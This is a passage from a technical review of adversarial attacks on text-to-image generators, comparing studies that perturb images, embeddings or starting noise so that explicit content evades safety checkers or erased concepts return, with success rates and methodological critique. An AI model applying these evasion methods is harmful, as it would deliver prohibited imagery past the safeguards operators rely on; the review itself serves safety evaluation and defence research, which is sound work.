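In *MMA-Diffusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) attacked prompts and images separately and then together. They tested the image attack on inpainting, in which the generator redraws a masked part of a picture. The attack perturbs the picture so that an explicit edit gets past the checker. The prompt supplies the unsafe content, so the perturbation only has to hide it. The people in the source pictures were synthetic, and the researchers first confirmed that the checker blocked each edit without the perturbation.

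In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) keep the prompt harmless and use the image to introduce the unsafe content. They train a network to perturb photographs so that the generator's latent resembles the one an unsafe prompt would produce. A second version, AdvI2I-Adaptive, is also designed to evade the safety checker and withstand random noise added to the uploaded image.

In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) studied the IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a generator take a picture as a prompt. Their attack perturbs a harmless picture until the generator's image encoder represents it much like an unsafe one. They assume an attacker who posts such pictures online, where innocent users find them, submit them to a service and blame the provider for the result. A safety checker doesn't fully defeat this plan, because a user who gets a refusal still learns that the service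 produced something unsafe. The attack is therefore not designed to evade the checker.

Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, presented PReMA, an attack that perturbs a picture so that, with a fixed harmless prompt, the generated region matches an unsafe target image. They also tested a version designed to stay below the checker's thresholds.

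| Attack | Where the objective is measured | What the attacker knows | Generators | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, image attack | Checker's embedding space | Generator and checker | Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | L2 norm of 16 |
| AdvI2I | Generator's latent space | Generator | InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | L∞ norm of 64/255 |
| AdvI2I-Adaptive | Generator's latent space and checker's embedding space | Generator and checker | As above | As above |
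| Adapter attack | Embedding space of the generator's image encoder | That encoder only | Twelve combinations of generator, adapter and task | L∞ norm of 8/255 |
| PReMA | Pixel space of the output; with evasion, also the checker's embedding space | Generator; with evasion, also the checker | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, Kandinsky 2.1 and 2.2 | None in the published algorithm |

All of these attacks change the colour values of an input picture. AdvI2I does this indirectly, by optimising the weights of the perturbing network, but its limit still applies to the pixels. The adapter attack is grey-box, and the three versions that evade the checker are white-box.

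The perturbation limits differ too much for the studies to show which objective works best. AdvI2I can change each colour value by up to a quarter of its full range, which is eight times the adapter attack's limit and 25 times the limit in UnsafeBench. If colour values run from 0 to 1, MMA-Diffusion's limit amounts to about 0.018 per value when spread evenly over a 512-pixel picture. Wang and colleagues' algorithm does nothing to keep the perturbations small, although they describe them as imperceptible.

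### Results with the checker switched on

The table gives end-to-end success rates for sexual content against Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, with one try per input. Six people judged the outputs for the original MMA-Diffusion test and for PReMA, and NudeNet's detector classified the rest.

| Attack | Generator | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, original test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | – | 78.7% |
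| MMA-Diffusion, re-run in the AdvI2I study | InstructPix2Pix | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, re-run in the AdvI2I study | Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| AdvI2I | InstructPix2Pix | 81.5% | 18.0% |
| AdvI2I | Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | 82.5% | 10.5% |
| AdvI2I-Adaptive | InstructPix2Pix | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| AdvI2I-Adaptive | Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting | 78.5% | 72.0% |
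| PReMA without evasion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 12.0% |
| PReMA with evasion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 74.0% |

AdvI2I shows the conflict between content and evasion most clearly. The plain version produces nudity in 81.5% of cases on InstructPix2Pix, but the checker blocks most of these outputs. The adaptive version adds evasion to the objective, which lowers the nudity rate without the checker by only 3.5 percentage points, or 7 of the 200 test cases, and raises the rate with the checker on from 18.0% to 70.5%. About 22% of the plain attack's nude outputs pass the checker, compared with about 90% of the adaptive version's. PReMA shows a similar jump. An attacker who ignores the checker faces this conflict, but an attacker with full access can largely avoid it against this particular checker.

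Stable Diffusion's checker has no rule for violence, yet turning it on cut the plain AdvI2I attack's success rate on violent content from 80.0% to 32.5% with InstructPix2Pix. The adaptive version still succeeded 70.5% of the time. The photographs came from a collection of suggestive pictures, so the checker was probably reacting to exposed bodies. Of PReMA's "disturbing" targets, 42.0% got through without evasion and 88.0% with it. In both studies, evasion prevented largely accidental blocks, so neither result shows how a checker built to detect violence would perform.

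The AdvI2I test probably makes the attack look stronger than it is. Zeng and colleagues drew the training and test pairs from the same 200 photographs and ten prompts. On new photographs, AdvI2I-Adaptive's success rate on InstructPix2Pix was 65.0%, apparently with the checker off, compared with 78.0% in the main test. They also counted exposed male chests as nudity. The main results don't include unperturbed photographs, and some edits of suggestive pictures would probably contain nudity without an attack. That share could be substantial, since the weakest attack they tried, which uses only the generator's autoencoder, succeeded 19.0% of the time on InstructPix2Pix and 41.5% on inpainting with the checker off. These problems matter less when comparing the plain and adaptive versions, which started from the same photographs.

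With the checker on, AdvI2I-Adaptive's success rate also rose with the perturbation limit, from 61.0% at half the usual limit to 72.5% at double. For the usual limit, the paper gives 70.5% in one table and 72.0% in another. Even the smallest of these limits is more than twelve times the one in UnsafeBench, so the results don't show whether a perturbation as faint as UnsafeBench's could evade the checker through the whole pipeline.

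The original MMA-Diffusion test used only 60 pictures, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues gave each perturbed picture four tries, and 88.5% succeeded at least once. If every try had an independent 78.7% chance of success, 99.8% of the pictures would have succeeded at least once. Some pictures must therefore fail almost every time, even with new starting noise.

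### Results where the checker only scored the outputs

Many of the other rates in these studies come from a different kind of test, in which the researchers run the generator without a filter, give the outputs to one or more checkers and count an output as a success if a checker flags it. This measures whether the attack produces unsafe content. If the same checkers were used as filters, they would block exactly the images counted as successes.

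PReMA illustrates the difference. Wang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no filter running, then applied Stable Diffusion's checker to the outputs. The checker flagged 80.0% of the outputs for sexual targets, which they report as the attack success rate. A live checker that behaved the same way would have let through at most 20%. This fits the 12.0% success rate in their test with the checker on, where human raters also had to find the picture unsafe. Their headline figure for sexual content on this model, 64.0%, does not correspond to any filter in practical use. It averages the 80.0% with 48.0% from Q16, which its developers did not build to detect nudity.

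The results of the prompt attack in *MMA-Diffusion* are hard to interpret for the same reason. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 54.2% of the first pictures generated from the attack's prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Prompts without any listed words can therefore still produce unsafe pictures, but the output checker would have blocked the flagged ones.

The adapter study has the best baselines. For each condition in the text-to-image task, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from 20 perturbed paintings and 50 text prompts. They repeated this with unperturbed paintings, and generated 250 more pictures from an openly unsafe image prompt. An operator or user can set the weight of the image prompt, which was 0.75 for the following figures. Across five generators, NudeNet found nudity in at most 0.9% of the pictures from unperturbed paintings, between 57.3% and 83.1% of those from perturbed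 paintings, and at least 95.2% of those from the unsafe prompt. The perturbation causes the nudity, and on some models it is almost as effective as an explicit picture.

When the weight was 0.25, NudeNet found nudity in at most 20.5% of the outputs from each of the five generators, so the attack's strength depends heavily on a setting the attacker doesn't control. A smaller perturbation also weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the weight at 0.75, the attack still produced nudity in 30.3% of the pictures when the perturbation was limited to 2/255. That limit is slightly below the one in UnsafeBench, so a very faint perturbation can survive the whole pipeline when it targets the image encoder at the start.

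A perturbation can survive the pipeline and still produce an image that the checker blocks. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged between 76.0% and 94.8% of the outputs from perturbed paintings, so at most 24.0% could have passed it on any of the five generators, and only about 5% on three of them. The attack copies the unsafe target well enough for a checker to recognise it.

Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with AdvI2I, whose perturbing network was not public at the time. They estimated AdvI2I's best possible performance by feeding an unsafe embedding straight into a text-to-image generator. NudeNet found nudity in 58.5% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Chen and colleagues concluded that even an ideal AdvI2I would do worse than their attack. The estimate isn't a general upper limit, because AdvI2I reached 81.5% and 82.5% on editing models derived from Stable Diffusion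 1.5. Editing starts from a photograph of a person, which may make nudity easier to produce than starting from text alone.

### Does MMA-Diffusion's image attack pass a checker?

Yang and colleagues report 78.7% against Stable Diffusion's checker, but the comparison table by Shi and colleagues lists the attack as unable to bypass a checker.

The re-run in the AdvI2I study supports the original claim. Zeng and colleagues made the task harder by training the perturbations to work across many photographs and prompts, rather than computing one per photograph. The attack produced less nudity than in the original test, but switching on the checker reduced its success only from 68.5% to 64.5% on InstructPix2Pix and from 42.0% to 39.5% on inpainting. About 94% of the nude outputs passed the checker on both models.

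The table entry is therefore wrong as a general statement, though it is closer to the truth for an attacker who can't see inside the checker, the case Mirage addresses. When Yang and colleagues gave the same perturbed pictures to pipelines with other checkers, the first-try success rate was 23.6% against MultiHeaded and 15.5% against Q16. (These figures follow their table; their text gives the higher rate to Q16.) Even these rates may overstate the attack's success, because the researchers describe confirming that the built-in checker blocked the unperturbed edits but describe no such control for the other two. Some of the pictures might have passed those checkers without the perturbation.

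The image attack also relies on the prompt for its unsafe content, so a prompt filter could stop the request before the perturbed image has any effect. Yang and colleagues combined the perturbed images with disguised prompts and still reached a 75.5% success rate against Stable Diffusion's checker. However, Zeng and colleagues found that four simple text filters cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's disguised prompts from 100% to between 0% and 10%. A service with such a filter and an output checker would probably stop most of these combined attacks. AdvI2I and PReMA use harmless prompts, which contain nothing for a text filter to detect.

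### Attacks without full access

PReMA's results suggest that the generator matters as well as the checker. When perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were used on Kandinsky 2.2, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 62.0% of the resulting images, compared with 50.0% for perturbations computed on Kandinsky 2.2 itself. Perturbations transferred from Kandinsky 2.2 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached only 8.0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor transfer between architectures limits the attack in practice. No checker was filtering outputs during these runs, so they measure whether unsafe content transfers, not whether the attack evades a checker, which also depends on keeping the output from crossing the checker's threshold.

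The adapter attack needs much less knowledge, because many image adapters share a few public encoders. Under the right conditions, an attacker who knows only the encoder can make a generator produce unsafe content. But none of the four studies shows a high success rate with such limited knowledge against an active checker that the attacker doesn't know. The high rates with the checker on (64.5% to 78.7%, excluding the weak inpainting re-run of MMA-Diffusion) all come from attackers who had the checker's weights, concept vectors and thresholds. A company that runs Stable Diffusion's published checker on a published generator is exposed to this kind of attack. The studies barely measure the weaker attacks that are possible against a private checker.

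### When the judge misses unsafe pictures

In the adapter study's main results, Chen and colleagues treat NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker as reliable. In an appendix, they measure how often each misses an unsafe picture. NudeNet missed 4.4% to 14.4% of them, depending on the generator, and Stable Diffusion's checker missed 3.2% to 6.4%. NudeNet tended to fail on poor-quality pictures and small body parts, while Stable Diffusion's checker tended to fail on complex scenes, as Rando and colleagues had found. False alarms were rare, except that Stable Diffusion's checker wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe pictures from one version of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model.

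An attack looks weaker than it is when the judge misses pictures it should flag. The earlier formula for an imperfect judge can be inverted to estimate the true rate from the measured one. The table does this for the adapter attack's nudity rates at a weight of 0.75. The last column is calculated from the published error rates, not measured. "Global" and "Plus" are two types of adapter, and Kolors is another image generator.

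| Generator and adapter | Missed by NudeNet | Nudity rate reported | Nudity rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Global | 5.6% | 83.1% | 88.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Plus | 6.0% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| SDXL, Global | 4.4% | 57.3% | 59.6% |
| SDXL, Plus | 8.8% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Kolors, Plus | 14.4% | 70.5% | 82.4% |

Before correction, Kolors appears clearly more resistant than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Afterwards, most of the difference is gone.

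The correction assumes that NudeNet has the same error rate on every set of pictures, which is doubtful. On SDXL with the Plus adapter, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 94.7% of the outputs, and the same correction raises this to 97.7%. The two classifiers' rates remain more than 30 points apart. They may differ in what they count as unsafe, since the checker can flag a suggestive picture in which no listed body part is exposed. Alternatively, NudeNet may miss far more of the perturbed outputs than its measured error rate suggests, and data from Chen and colleagues partly support this explanation. Raising the weight from 0.75 to 1.0 brings outputs closer to the unsafe target, yet on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Plus adapter NudeNet's rate fell from 82.2% to 70.6% while the other checker's hardly changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer image quality.

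In tests with a live checker, the judge can undercount successes if it misses the same pictures as the checker. Both can miss a small explicit region in a busy scene. If AdvI2I-Adaptive produces many such scenes, NudeNet misses some of the successes, and the true end-to-end rate is above 70.5%. Human raters avoid this problem, so the MMA-Diffusion and PReMA figures are easier to trust despite their small samples.

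When a test uses Stable Diffusion's safety checker only to score the outputs, it counts an unsafe picture that the checker misses as a failed attack, although that picture would reach the user in a live pipeline.

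## Tests that perturb embeddings or latents directly

The pipeline attacks changed the pixels of an uploaded picture. Other experiments directly change an embedding, a latent or the starting noise. How realistic this is depends on whose computer holds the vector. Anyone can download an autoencoder, edit a latent at home, decode it and upload the resulting picture, but users of a hosted model can't edit the vectors inside the provider's system.

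### An embedding attack on a prompt classifier

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, built a defence for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then attacked it. The defence puts learned vectors in front of the prompt's embedding to steer the denoising towards a safe version of the request. These vectors can also spoil harmless pictures, so a small classifier (a CLIP encoder followed by a three-layer network) reads the prompt and sets their strength. It gives the prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1, and the generator receives

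> v′ = γ · v*,

where v* is a defensive vector at full strength. A score near 1 applies the whole defence, and a score near 0 almost switches it off.

The attacker in the stress test knew every part of the system and used projected gradient descent to perturb the pooled text embedding, the single vector that summarises the prompt for the classifier.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
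|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts classified correctly | 99.13% | 69.63% |
| Harmless prompts classified correctly | 93.00% | 81.50% |
| Mean toxicity score of unsafe prompts | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Mean toxicity score of harmless prompts | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Generated images judged unsafe | 6.25% | 11.00% |

The classifier lost almost 30 points of accuracy on unsafe prompts, but the share of unsafe images rose by less than five points, probably because a misclassified prompt still gets part of the defence. The mean score was 0.59, so on average more than half of the defence's strength remained. In the main experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe images for 38.19% of prompts with no defence, so the attack seems to have undone only a small part of the protection.

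The 6.25% starting rate is higher than the 2.36% in the main experiment, apparently because the stress test used a different training setup. MultiHeaded classified the images, and Jing and colleagues had also used it to select the safe prompts for training, which may make the defence look more effective than it is. The attack also pushed harmless prompts towards the "unsafe" label. This doesn't help anyone evade the filter, but it probably explains why harmless pictures matched their prompts less well afterwards.

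A remote user can send only words, so copying the attack would require a prompt that describes the same picture and has a vector close to the perturbed one. Such a prompt may not exist. Jing and colleagues also tried 200 harmful prompts from two existing jailbreak methods, and the defended model produced unsafe images for 1.25% and 0.42% of them, compared with 13.75% and 8.40% without the defence. Those methods did not target this classifier, so a prompt attack that does could succeed more often.

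### Latent and pixel attacks on the same object classifiers

Shaar and colleagues ran latent and pixel attacks on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 object categories. They computed each perturbation on one known classifier, then applied it to nine classifiers, including the known one. Five of the nine are convolutional networks, and four are wholly or partly transformers. The nominal perturbation limit was an L∞ norm of 16/255, or 0.063. Six of the seven rival attacks change pixels.

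The table gives the share of pictures misclassified. The "typical change" is the root-mean-square change per colour value, calculated from the published image-quality scores. For the pixel attacks, it is the value for the attack with the best overall average.

| Known classifier | Latent, all nine | Best pixel, all nine | Latent, transformers | Best pixel, transformers | Typical change, latent | Typical change, pixel |
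|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 86.5% | 72.8% | 0.077 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 91.7% | 82.5% | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 97.2% | 63.8% | 0.115 | 0.057 |

The three known classifiers are all convolutional, and the latent attack has its clearest advantage when it transfers from them to transformers. Between convolutional networks, the best pixel attack was often stronger. For example, with ResNet-50 as the known classifier, the best pixel attack fooled VGG-16 on 98.2% of pictures, compared with 92.8% for the latent attack.

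The last two columns weaken the comparison considerably. If every colour value moves by at most 0.063, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 0.063. The latent attack's typical change exceeds that in all three rows, so many of its pictures must have exceeded the limit, which the method enforces only through a penalty. Its changes were 1.7 times as large as those of the best pixel attack in the first two rows and twice as large in the third, where its lead was greatest. Shaar and colleagues found that raising the nominal limit from 4/255 to 32/255 kept the success rate at roughly 89.5% to 89.9%, which confirms that the limit hardly restrained the search.

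Some of the excess comes from the autoencoder. Encoding and decoding the photographs with no attack produced a typical change of 0.050, more than that of the best pixel attack made with ResNet-50. Reconstruction alone had a success rate of 10.2%, so lost detail accounts for only a small part of the attack's success, though it takes up much of the perturbation budget.

The perturbations were also noticeable. Eight people viewed pictures one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched pictures original, but only 19.0% of those from the latent attack and 11.5% of those from P2FA, the best pixel attack on average for the two ResNets.

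The successful perturbations survived the targets' standard preprocessing, but Shaar and colleagues did not vary that preprocessing to see when the attack starts to fail. They did test including random resizing and cropping in the search. This raised average success from 82.0% to 90.3% with periodic smoothing of the latent, and from 96.8% to 98.1% without smoothing.

The study explains the latent attack's good transfer by the smoothness of its perturbations, and its measurements show that the attack concentrates its changes in broad variations instead of fine texture. But further smoothing of the latent cut success from 96.8% to 82.0%. Smoothing also made the perturbation smaller, so the drop doesn't rule out this explanation, but it suggests that size contributed to the high success rates. The study doesn't include an equally large and smooth pixel attack to separate the two effects.

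The latent attack also had the highest average success against five defences, at 70.8% when computed on ResNet-50, compared with 47.9% for the best rival. The same doubt about size applies to this result. The latent attack was slower, taking 38 seconds per picture compared with between half a second and 23 seconds for the pixel attacks.

### Changing the latent during denoising

Shaar and colleagues use only the autoencoder of a diffusion model. Other attacks also run the denoising network, and most of these change only one latent, often the starting noise. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this works poorly because the early disturbance grows with each step and degrades both the image and the attack. Their method, HAM, changes the latent repeatedly during denoising.

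HAM starts with an ordinary photograph and runs the denoising process backwards to find a series of latents that reproduces it. It then denoises forwards from a point partway along. At each step it simulates the steps still to come, decodes the result, and computes the gradient of a known classifier's loss with respect to the current latent. After moving the latent along a version of that gradient, it applies a correction:

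> ẑ_t ← μ(z*_t) + σ(z*_t) · (ẑ_t − μ(ẑ_t)) / σ(ẑ_t)

Here ẑ_t is the altered latent, z*_t is the latent from the unaltered series at the same step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within each channel. The correction keeps the spatial pattern of the change but restores each channel's original mean and standard deviation. This makes the denoising network's input more like its training data, so its noise predictions stay more accurate.

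Wang, Wang and colleagues report that HAM improves transfer by 10% to 20% against ordinary classifiers and by over 10.5% against defended ones. Its images also score better on two automatic measures of quality. HAM is an "unrestricted" attack, meaning that it has no fixed limit on pixel changes and may alter shapes, colours or textures as long as the result looks natural. The reported gains are evidence for changing the latent at several steps instead of one, but they don't show that latent attacks beat pixel attacks of the same size.

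Both studies attacked general image classifiers, so we can only infer that their results apply to NSFW checkers. The inference is plausible because checkers are also neural networks trained on photographs, but a 90% success rate on ImageNet gives very little indication of the rate on Stable Diffusion's checker. An attack on an object classifier with 1,000 labels succeeds if it produces any of the 999 wrong ones, even another breed of dog, whereas evading a safety checker requires one specific error. One of Shaar and colleagues' targets, ViT-B/16, is similar in design to the transformer version of CLIP's image encoder, but it learned from object labels rather than the captions used to train CLIP.

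### Starting noise and concepts that come back

Most work on starting noise tests models that developers have retrained to suppress a concept. Komaei Koma and colleagues drew the noise at random instead of optimising it, so their test resembles a user of a hosted service trying one seed after another. They generated pictures from 200 prompts for nudity, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 others, and counted a picture as a failure if the detector Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5. For prompts that passed with the fixed seed, they measured the share of pictures from the other seeds that failed. This share ranged from 1% to 55% across nine suppression methods, and was 7% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 31% for SAFREE.

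They call this "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that a test with one seed gives an illusion of safety. This applies more to individual prompts than to the overall rate. Erased Stable Diffusion failed on 14.0% of pictures with the fixed seed and 12.8% with the 20 others, so the single-seed test estimated the average quite well, but it couldn't show that any particular prompt was safe. If each prompt that passed had an independent 7% chance of producing a nude picture on each new seed, 20 tries would produce at least one for 77% of those prompts, or for fewer if the failures cluster on a few prompts.

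Komaei Koma and colleagues then changed how the suppression methods learn. Standard training draws starting noise from a normal distribution p(x_T), and most draws never produce the unwanted concept. The new method aims for a distribution proportional to

> p(x_T) · A(x_T, c),

where A is a detector's confidence that the picture generated from noise x_T shows the concept c. In practice, the software generates pictures from 20 random draws, scores them with NudeNet, and updates the model on the four with the highest scores. The table shows the share of pictures that Open-NSFW2 flagged over 20 seeds, before and after this change.

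| Generator | Suppression method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Erased Stable Diffusion | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ACE | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | EAP | 28.6% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | RECELER | 17.3% | 8.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Erased Stable Diffusion | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | EAP | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DUO | 31.1% | 23.5% |
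| FLUX.1 [dev] | EraseAnything | 25.1% | 17.6% |

The method reduced failures by 44% to 88% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but by only 25% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 30% on FLUX.1 [dev]. Each of the two newer models was tested with only one suppression method, so the smaller reduction could be due to the model or the suppression method.

Five people also labelled 2,000 pictures for each method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their labels matched the detector's results in showing that all four methods improved, but the size of the improvement sometimes differed. For RECELER, they found nudity in 33.0% of pictures before the change and 21.8% after it, a much smaller relative improvement than the detector measured.

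Random draws can miss rare starting points that a deliberate search would find. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) worked backwards from pictures of suppressed concepts and found, for every picture in its dataset, a starting latent from which the retrained model reproduced it. These latents were also likely under the normal distribution from which generators draw their noise. Reproductions of nudity were more accurate than those of finely textured subjects such as Van Gogh's style. However, the search requires having the picture already. Recovering it shows that the model can still draw the concept, but not that an ordinary user would generate it by chance.

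*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with an attack called IVO. It finds a starting latent from a reference picture in the same way, then optimises that latent so that the retrained model's predictions match those of the original model for the same prompt. A second term in the objective keeps the output close to the prompt's meaning. In tests on eight suppression methods, IVO brought concepts back more effectively than the other attacks tested. But it needs the original model, and anyone who has that can generate the picture without attacking the retrained copy. IVO is therefore more useful for auditing a suppression method than for predicting what users will do.

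An attacker can sometimes recover a suppressed concept without using gradients. Samplers can add fresh noise at each denoising step, and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) raised that noise above its usual level. In tests of 13 concepts and three suppression methods, the retrained models produced the target concepts close to 0% of the time with the standard deterministic sampler, and more often with the extra noise. Someone who runs the model can easily change the noise level, but a user of a hosted service can do so only if the service exposes that setting.

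### Suppression inside the model and a separate checker

A starting latent that brings nudity back has defeated the model's training, but a safety checker could still block the image. Open-NSFW2 flagged every failure that Komaei Koma and colleagues counted, so it would have blocked them all if it had been running as a filter at the same threshold.

A different detector might not. Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the count with NudeNet, again using 4,000 pictures per method.

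| Model | Flagged by Open-NSFW2 | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 3,408 | 2,700 |
| With Erased Stable Diffusion | 510 | 212 |
| With ACE | 491 | 227 |
| With EAP | 1,142 | 395 |
| With RECELER | 693 | 251 |

NudeNet flagged 79% as many of the unmodified model's pictures as Open-NSFW2 did, but only 35% to 46% as many of the four retrained models' pictures. Human labels also differed more from Open-NSFW2's results on a retrained model. People found nudity in 90% of the unmodified model's pictures, close to Open-NSFW2's 85%, but in 24.0% of Erased Stable Diffusion's, nearly twice Open-NSFW2's 12.8%. People labeled pictures from only 100 prompts, so the samples don't match exactly.

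Nudity that survives suppression seems harder for detectors to recognise, perhaps because it is partial or distorted. If so, a provider who combines a retrained model with a checker can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the two separate rates, because the checker is most likely to miss the same pictures that get past the retrained model's suppression.

Li and colleagues point out that an optimised latent may also cause the detector to report a concept that isn't in the picture. They therefore use CLIP similarity as well, to check how closely each output matches the prompt. Unlike AdvI2I-Adaptive, these starting-noise attacks don't include evading a checker in their objectives.

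### Why the published rates don't rank the spaces

A brief search found no study that attacked one NSFW checker through pixels, embeddings and latents under a common budget, though one may exist. Research on suppressed concepts comes closer. According to Li and colleagues, the M-ErasureBench benchmark tests attacks through text prompts, learned embeddings and latents obtained by inverting images. These attacks all try to make a model generate a suppressed concept, so their success rates don't measure how often they evade a checker.

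Success rates from separate studies don't establish whether embeddings are harder to attack than images. Qu and colleagues' pixel attack flipped nearly every label on conventional NSFW classifiers, while Jing and colleagues' embedding attack flipped about 30% of the labels on unsafe prompts. But the classifiers take different inputs, images in one case and prompt embeddings in the other, and were trained on different data.

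The budgets have no common unit either. An experimenter can decode a perturbed latent and measure how much the picture has changed, as was done for Shaar and colleagues' attack. The vector in Jing and colleagues' test can't be converted this way, because their classifier takes a prompt as input and there is no picture to measure. In an attack on starting noise, two nearby noise vectors can produce clearly different pictures, and neither is the "original" against which to measure a change. A more natural limit for such an attack is how probable the vector is under the normal distribution, which has no equivalent in pixels.

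Even rates from a single paper can mislead. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that ACE produced nudity in 12.3% of images generated from ordinary prompts and random noise, but in 2.8% under a white-box attack that optimises the prompt. An attacker with full access could fall back on the ordinary prompts, so the attack should produce nudity at least as often as they do. The two tests must therefore differ in their prompts or scoring.

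The ranking hardly matters to an attacker with full knowledge of a conventional image classifier, because pixel attacks already succeed almost every time. It matters much more when the checker's weights are secret. The best direct evidence for that case is Shaar and colleagues' result on object classifiers, although its budgets were unequal.

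## Black-box tests and deployed services

If a hosted service keeps its checker's weights and thresholds private, an outsider can't run the attacks that did best in the white-box pipeline tests. The outsider can still transfer an attack from public models, or query the service repeatedly and learn from its responses. Mirage, the attack by Shi and colleagues, uses both methods.

### Mirage against three checkers

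Mirage perturbs a harmless picture that the attacker submits as an image prompt. It first uses a public encoder to steer the output towards a prohibited target and away from commonly blocked concepts, then refines the perturbation by querying the system. The targets were 200 explicit or offensive pictures and 100 written descriptions from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

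Shi and colleagues tested the generators Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Kandinsky 2.2. They paired each with three checkers, one at a time: Stable Diffusion's own checker, a vision transformer published by Falconsai that labels a whole image as safe or unsafe, and NudeNet's body-part detector. Perturbations were limited to an L∞ norm of 8/255, and the attacker had up to 20 queries per target.

Each cell in the table gives the bypass rate, then the share of attempts that passed the filter and resembled the target closely enough to count as a success.

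| Generator | Target | Stable Diffusion's checker | Vision transformer | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Text | 100% / 84.0% | 90.0% / 80.0% | 96.0% / 84.0% |
| SDXL | Text | 100% / 96.0% | 95.0% / 94.0% | 98.0% / 75.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Text | 100% / 51.0% | 100% / 63.0% | 100% / 64.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Picture | 80.0% / 79.5% | 18.5% / 18.0% | 43.5% / 43.0% |
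| SDXL | Picture | 100% / 98.0% | 28.0% / 28.0% | 98.0% / 97.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Picture | 100% / 64.0% | 100% / 81.5% | 100% / 82.0% |

Shi and colleagues simulated a deployment by running the generators and checkers themselves. They attacked no commercial service, so no company could suspend their account after repeated refusals.

The attacker also knew more than a black-box attacker would. Mirage avoids the concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion's checker, so the results against that checker are grey-box. The other two checkers are a fairer test of an attack on hidden rules, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 they let through far fewer of the outputs aimed at explicit pictures than Stable Diffusion's checker did. Shi and colleagues also used one public encoder for the two Stable Diffusion models and a larger one for Kandinsky, so they probably chose encoders that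 match the generators' own. They acknowledge that finding a good stand-in for a fully private system is harder.

The Kandinsky results are difficult to interpret. Nearly every output passed on the first query, whichever checker was running. Either all three checkers fail badly on this generator's pictures, or many of the pictures weren't explicit. Kandinsky's unfiltered outputs were less similar to the picture targets than those of the Stable Diffusion models (0.51 on average, versus about 0.61), which somewhat supports the second explanation. The success rates for picture targets also differ by 18 points between checkers. Checkers that block almost nothing can't cause this, so something else must have varied between the runs.

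Shi and colleagues measured success by CLIP similarity to the target, without an independent judge who could have settled whether the outputs were unsafe. Chen and colleagues, who use the same kind of measure in their prompt-rewriting attack OptJail, had four people label how well 200 generated images matched the original requests. The labels agreed with the CLIP score, sorted into three bands, for 164 of the images. This supports CLIP as a measure of general resemblance, but it doesn't show that the CLIP score drops when a picture keeps its pose and setting but loses its nudity. An attack designed to avoid concepts like "nude" might well produce such pictures.

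### What the queries add

Shi and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to see which ones mattered. The table lists the bypass rates.

| Version of the attack | Target | Stable Diffusion's checker | Vision transformer | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the target only | Text | 43.0% | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Also avoids blocked concepts | Text | 63.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% |
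| Also uses queries | Text | 100% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Aims at the target only | Picture | 4.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Also avoids blocked concepts | Picture | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Also uses queries | Picture | 80.0% | 18.5% | 43.5% |

The simplest version serves as a control. With picture targets, the three checkers blocked at least 95.5% of its outputs, so these targets led to pictures that the checkers recognise as unsafe. With text targets, Stable Diffusion's checker passed 43.0% of its outputs before the attacker tried to evade it. The high rates for text targets therefore include many pictures that needed little or no evasion to pass.

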